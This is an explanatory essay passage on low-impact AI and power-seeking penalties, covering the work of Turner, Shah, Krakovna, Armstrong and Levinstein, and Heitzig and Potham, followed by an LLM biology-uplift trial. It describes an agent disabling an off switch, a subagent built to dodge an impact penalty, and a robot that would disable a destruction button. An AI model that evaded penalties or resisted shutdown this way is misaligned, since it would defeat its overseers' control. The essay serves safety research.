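V(act) and V(nothing) are the best scores the agent could expect to earn on its own goal after this turn if it acts or does nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. L is what the agent would lose by wasting this turn. The formula leaves out the reward from the turn itself, so that the agent isn't penalised for doing its task, and it excludes losses, so that the agent can use up an opportunity that comes only once. Turner divides by L because a very capable agent is always close to its best possible score, so even a large gain in power barely raises what it can expect to earn.

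He tested this on a grid with an off switch. Under the earlier penalty, a learning agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever the penalty's weight, λ, was 1 or less. Under the new one, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, so a designer could use a much smaller weight and still keep the agent from disabling the switch.

Armstrong described a way round this version as well, though Turner credits someone called Ofer with pointing it out first. Suppose the agent is partway through building a subagent, which will be finished a turn later if the agent pauses. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is late. The best score is then the same whether the agent carries on or pauses, so carrying on incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, as before. Turner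 thought the fault lay in how the formula measures inaction, and expected that a better design could correct it, but he admitted that none of his other improvements had fixed the problem.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, doubted that the new penalty would protect people even without subagents. On Turner's account, what matters to people is their ability to achieve their own goals. The agent's goal differs from theirs, or nobody would need a penalty. It is therefore unclear why limiting the agent's ability to achieve its goal should preserve people's ability to achieve theirs. The limit would do so if both abilities depended on the agent's general power, but Shah didn't believe that the penalty would keep this power low unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

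Krakovna had a similar worry about the weight λ. Because the task and the penalty push the agent in opposite directions on the same goal, she expected it either to do nothing or to pursue its goal without restraint, depending on the value of λ. She also objected that the new version can't prevent side effects even in principle. In SafeLife, an agent could destroy every green pattern without becoming any better at its own task, and so without any penalty. Another of her examples is an AI system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic.

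Turner accepted that penalties of this kind are poorly suited to SafeLife and that his formulas didn't work as well as he had hoped. He was trying to deal with superintelligent systems, which he expected to avoid breaking vases as long as people could punish them for it. This doesn't answer the virus example, where there may be nobody left to punish the system.

The disagreement also showed how hard it is to say what such a penalty should forbid. Turner said he could tell a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire him if he increased the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. He was unsure which of these would count as increasing capacity. Each could be part of making this month's paperclips and also leave the factory able to make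 more next month. Like turning the key through its first eighty degrees, each can be described as part of performing the action or as preparation for it. Turner said these were good questions and still thought the idea had some merit.

### Steps the agent already foresaw

Shah raised a further difficulty, which concerns any attempt to measure how much ability an agent gains. Suppose that on Sunday Ana has a blank key, a file and a free week, and that nothing is left to chance. Her best chance of flooding the field by Friday night is 1, because she could cut the key, walk to the gate and turn the lock. Once she has cut the key, her best chance is still 1. It is also 1 when she reaches the gate and when she turns the lock. An optimal planner in a world without chance already counts everything it could do later, so its attainable score never changes as it carries out its plan. (With discounting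 the score rises a little at each step, but only because the goal is getting nearer.)

Turner agreed, and added that chance makes no difference on average. If the locksmith has a 50% chance of having a blank, Ana's best chance before she asks is 0.5. Afterwards it is either 1 or 0, which average 0.5. An optimal planner can be lucky, but it can't expect to gain ability by following its plan, so in a sense it always had the power it seems to be gaining.

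Whether cutting a key counts as making an action possible depends on what we compare it with, even though it looks like a clear case.

| What we compare cutting the key with | Ana's best chance of a flood in the comparison | Her best chance after cutting it | Enabling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own position just before, on her own beliefs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pausing for a day, when she could cut the key tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
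| Pausing for a day, when she must return the file tonight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Her position just before, on the farmer's belief that she can't cut keys | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ana files the same key in every row. The second row is the stepwise baseline, which creates a problem for designers because an agent with plenty of time can prepare with almost no penalty. Each day's preparation could have waited until the next day, so no single day's work adds much to what the agent could achieve, and the agent is penalised only for steps it couldn't have put off.

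In Case B, too, the enabling effect depends on the choice of baseline, though this is less obvious. Ana's giving Ben the key has an enabling effect only if we compare it with a week in which she stays at home and he has no key. If Ben already knows on Sunday that she will bring it on Monday, then on his beliefs his best chance of a flood is already 1 before she arrives, so the handover doesn't raise it.

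The last row is probably closest to what people mean by "gaining power". The farmer watches Ana at her workbench and realises that she could open his gate, though she could have cut the key at any time that week. Turner suspected that people judge who is gaining power by some rough rule of thumb, and Shah's point made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power".

A designer could measure the agent's ability using beliefs less accurate than its own, as the farmer does. Shah objected that this measure leaves out what the agent understands about the world, including any route to power the designer hasn't thought of. If the designer uses the agent's own beliefs instead, the best planners will hardly ever appear to gain ability. Shah suggested studying agents that share a world with others and are too small to predict it completely. Such an agent could be surprised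 by what it became able to do.

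## AI systems meant to enable large effects by others

An agent can give other people a great deal of ability while gaining almost none itself, as Ana does when she cuts Ben a key and goes home. A designer trying to limit side effects will see this as a loophole, but it is also one way to get useful work out of a powerful AI system. The system would do little itself, and people would use what it gave them to produce large effects.

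### A penalty on what happens

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with a system that changes the world as little as possible, and then look for ways to make it useful. They give it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is its score on a task such as making paperclips, R is the size of its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. The task score has an upper limit but the penalty has none, so the system can't make up for an enormous impact by making an enormous number of paperclips.

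To measure R, they compare the world in which the system is on with one in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. They describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that turning on the system makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. This is close to T, our measure of actual effect. Unlike Turner's penalty, which concerns what an agent could do, R concerns what will happen, including what people will do with the system's help.

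A system with a heavy penalty of this kind won't knowingly help anyone cause a large effect. It wouldn't give us a cure for cancer, because we would use the cure and that would have a large effect. The designer could lower μ until the system starts to act, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting in between, since even the news that the system had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

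The simplest proposed exemption is to let the system send one message and leave the message's contents out of the penalty. The penalty still covers any other influence the system has, but not what people do after reading the message, much as a legal chain of causation may end at a person's free choice. This blocks other routes to harm, but the message can still be very dangerous.

A narrower exemption from the penalty works for a system that recommends one of a thousand stocks. A random choice would be the best performer one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds in which the recommended stock did best, so the system can pick the winner as long as the rest of the world looks as it would after a lucky guess. The system makes a good result much more likely, but people could have reached that result by luck.

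### Aiming the laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also show how two low-impact systems could have a large effect together. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if somebody supplies the right coordinates. A single low-impact system would not supply them, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers build two systems, Alice to supply the x-coordinate and Bob to supply the y-coordinate, and each measures its impact only in worlds where the other is off. With Bob off, the laser will almost certainly miss anyway, so a correct x-coordinate from Alice makes hardly any difference.

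Suppose that when either system is off, a random number replaces its coordinate and is correct one time in a thousand.

| Systems that are on | Chance that the laser hits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 |
| One | 0.001 |
| Both | 1 |

Alice measures its effect as the difference between the first two rows, which is 0.000999, and Bob gets the same result. But turning on both raises the chance of a hit by 0.999999, which is 1,001 times as much. More generally, if q is the chance of guessing a coordinate, each system's measured effect is q − q², while their joint effect is 1 − q². The joint effect is therefore 1 + 1/q times as large, and this ratio grows as the coordinates become harder to guess.

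A hit requires both coordinates. Each system removes one barrier and measures its effect as if the other barrier were still there. If a gate is both locked and wedged shut, for example, Ana could unlock it, assuming the wedge will hold, while Ben pulls out the wedge, assuming the lock will hold.

Suppose Alice scores 1 for a correct coordinate and μ is 10. The penalty is about 0.01, so Alice supplies the coordinate. If Alice also counted the worlds in which Bob is on, and gave them a probability of 99 per cent, its effect on the chance of a hit would be about 0.989. The penalty would then be 9.89, and Alice would stay silent. The scheme does not require anyone to deceive Alice. Because the designers have made it indifferent to what happens when Bob is on, it can be almost certain that Bob is on and still supply the coordinate.

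The scheme requires that neither system can observe the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could walk around, each would see the other working but have to act as if the other were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots would then invent complicated explanations for what they saw and stop behaving like low-impact laser aimers.

The indifference is also a risk, because the penalty covers only what would happen with Bob off. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the penalty can still stop Alice from hiding something dangerous in its coordinate, or from escaping and taking over. But a harm that requires both systems could avoid the penalty just as the deflection does. They encounter this problem when they consider letting Alice write a program that acts in the real world, where Bob is on. A program that does nothing if Bob is off and starts a nuclear war if Bob is on has a low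 impact by Alice's measure. The program's rule looks contrived, but they know of no easy way to exclude such rules.

Many low-impact systems could also have a large combined impact that nobody planned. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which doesn't mean the idea is safe.

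### The backup agent

Armstrong noticed a related problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, has also discussed. Two systems share a task, and if either stops, the other does all of it. Each system measures its own effect as 1 − 1 = 0, because the task gets done with or without it. If neither system worked, the task wouldn't get done, so their joint effect is 1.

The two backups are like Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at the same bottle. Each backup looks harmless because the other is assumed to be on, whereas Alice and Bob each look harmless because the other is assumed to be off. A designer who built both backups could fix the measurement by comparing the world with one in which neither exists. This fix is harder to apply if a system builds its own backup during an earlier task, since the pair may then do exactly what the system would have done alone.

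The Shapley value would assign each system half the joint effect in both cases. That would expose the backups, but it would also stop Alice and Bob from deflecting the asteroid. We want to count the backups' joint effect but not Alice and Bob's, apparently only because we approve of deflecting asteroids.

### Which consequences to allow

The same problem arises with the pink cars and with Yudkowsky's example of a system that cures cancer. The designer should allow patients to notice they are cured, hospitals to lose income and the population to rise, but should not allow the cure to keep replicating. If the designer penalises every effect, the system can reduce its penalty by cancelling out the good ones, such as by killing enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Exempting everything that follows from the cure would also exempt the replication.

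One proposal draws the line without value judgements by asking what usually follows from completing the task. Most ways of curing cancer would lead patients to notice the cure, while few would leave behind something that replicates. The test has trouble with dangerous tasks. If we ask a system to shut down a nuclear plant, we want it to take special care not to release radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting down that plant would release some. The result also depends on what counts as a different way of doing the task, and people could choose a definition that favours the answer they want.

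The distinction between enabling and performing suggests another test: a designer might exempt effects that depend on people's informed choices and count the rest. This test correctly exempts the income hospitals lose because patients decide not to go, and correctly counts the cure's replication, which happens without anybody deciding anything. But it fails in other cases. It would count at least part of the rise in population, because people don't decide to go on living. It would also count the replication of a vaccine that spread harmlessly from person to person, though we might be glad of it. And if somebody used the chemistry of the cure to make a poison, the test would exempt the deaths.

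Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful, and she credited Shah with the point. In Shah's example, AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe if people had cared about human superiority at games above almost everything else. A measure that ignores values must treat AlphaGo the same way in both cases, so it would either forbid the program in our world, where it was harmless, or permit it in a world where it would be a catastrophe. Turner thought it was too early to call the problem impossible, because people often confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it".

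Shah's example seems to rule out a measure that uses no information about values, but a designer may need very little. Yudkowsky suggests listing the few good effects a task should be allowed to have and minimising all others. Alternatively, the system could report the largest effects of its plan and let people decide which to accept. In both cases, the value judgements would come from the people who write the list or read the report.

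### Making human ability the objective

So far the designer has treated large effects as the danger and made exceptions for people's use of what a system provides. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead make it the system's objective to increase what people can do. Their system, which they call a robot, doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It has a wide list of goals that people might have, and for each goal g it estimates V(g), the chance that a person who pursued the goal would attain it. This estimate allows for the person's mistakes and habits and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

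W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

If Ben has a key and can choose whether the field is flooded or dry, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so his power is 1 bit. If the lock jams half the time, the sum is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and his power is about 0.32 bits, the same as his empowerment. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable results. If Ben can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and his power is 0 bits.

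Heitzig and Potham choose these formulas to satisfy a list of requirements, of which these are the main ones:

1. Relabelling the goals makes no difference, and a better chance of attaining any goal increases a person's power.
2. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives the person more power. Together with the first requirement, this leads to a sum over goals.
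3. If some new uncertainty makes every goal less likely in the same proportion, the robot's behaviour stays the same. This is why the formula raises the chances to a power.
4. Transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.
5. The robot cares about people's future power as well as their present power, and prefers to keep it fairly steady.

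The 2025 paper calls the choice of a logarithm somewhat arbitrary. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the logarithm by also requiring that a person's power over two unrelated matters equal the sum of that person's power over each. If Ben controls both the gate and the chapel door, he can bring about 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, so his power is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

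To combine people's power at a given moment, the robot tries to keep the following total low:

D = Σ 2^(−ξW)

The sum is over people, and ξ determines how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so that the robot can't justify taking away one person's last two-way choice by giving more power to one other person who already has such a choice. If Ben and the farmer each have 1 bit, D is ½ + ½ = 1. If Ben loses his bit, his term rises to 1, and the farmer's term keeps D above 1 however powerful the farmer becomes.

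With three people, however, this protection fails. D starts at 1.5, but if Ben loses his bit and the other two rise to 3 bits each, it falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and the robot prefers the result. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss. To protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

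The robot favours actions that lead to more human power over time, but doesn't always take the one that scores best, because its measure of power probably misses something important. In some simple situations that Heitzig and Potham analyse, it would limit the number of options it offers, since people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would usually let people pause it. But it would disable a button that destroyed it, unless it estimated that people were very unlikely to press it, because pressing it would end the robot's help permanently. This might take away an option that people badly need, even though the robot is built to increase their options.

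They tested the objective in a small simulation with one robot and one person, who was trying to reach a square beyond a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a clear case of enabling, since the robot opened the route and left the person to walk it. But with only one person, the simulation couldn't test how the robot divides power between people, and the person couldn't hurt anybody by reaching any of the squares.

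### When one person's ability costs another's

In the sluice-gate example, the same robot might give Ben a key that he could use to ruin the farmer. Suppose each of them has 1 bit of power and the key would raise Ben's to 2 bits. If he floods the field, the farmer can no longer choose what to plant and falls to 0 bits. Let p be the chance that Ben floods it, and consider only where the two men end up. With ξ set to 1, D is 1 without the key. With it, the average is

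¼ + ½(1 − p) + p = ¾ + p/2

which is less than 1 whenever p is below ½. The robot would prefer to give the key even to someone who was 40 per cent likely to flood the field. For other values of ξ, the cut-off in this example is 2^(−ξ). A designer who wanted the robot to refuse anyone more than 2 per cent likely to cause a flood would have to set ξ to about 5.6.

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they most probably won't, and to be even less willing to give them the means to harm others. They present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and say they haven't investigated people's ability to affect one another's power. In the example above, the robot's caution depends on ξ and on its estimate of p. It has to estimate p by averaging over goals Ben might have and allowing for his habits and social norms, without forming any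 belief about what he wants. A strong norm against flooding fields may lower p. But if two men have the same habits and only one has a grudge against the farmer, the robot can't take the grudge into account. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns people's goals.

An assistant can also reduce a bystander's abilities directly, even if the person it is helping is harmless. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's influence over what happened next. The assistant could move boxes, and a box it moved for the user might block a bystander in the same space. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These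 percentages count any reduction, however small, so they don't measure how much influence the bystander lost. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. These results support Heitzig and Potham's decision to count everyone's power, though they don't test their formula.

### Measuring uplift

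AI companies and governments also worry about what existing systems enable people to do, especially in biology. Researchers call the difference a system makes to people's success "uplift". They can measure it by setting people a task, letting only some of them use the system, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked individually on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

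Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of people to succeed without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. With only 6.6 per cent succeeding without language models, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

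Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with language models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants used models from mid-2025 with safety filters turned off. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier systems, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so even a participant who finished them all might not have managed a complete project alone.

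In our terms, uplift is an enabling effect. Everyone in the trial was trying to complete the tasks, so the trial measured how likely people were to succeed if they tried, not how many people would try. Like Heitzig and Potham's V(g), it measured success given how people actually act, mistakes included. The comparison group had the internet, and the same language models would probably have made more difference to people without it.

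Developers base some of their safety thresholds on a model's ability to help others cause harm, so that they can add safeguards before anyone has caused it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at that level.

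The expected number of extra successes is the number of people who try, multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of success. A developer can run a trial before release to estimate that increase, but has no comparable way to find out how many people will try. A threshold based on ability lets the developer act without knowing that number, but the same safeguards then apply whether ten people would misuse the model or none.
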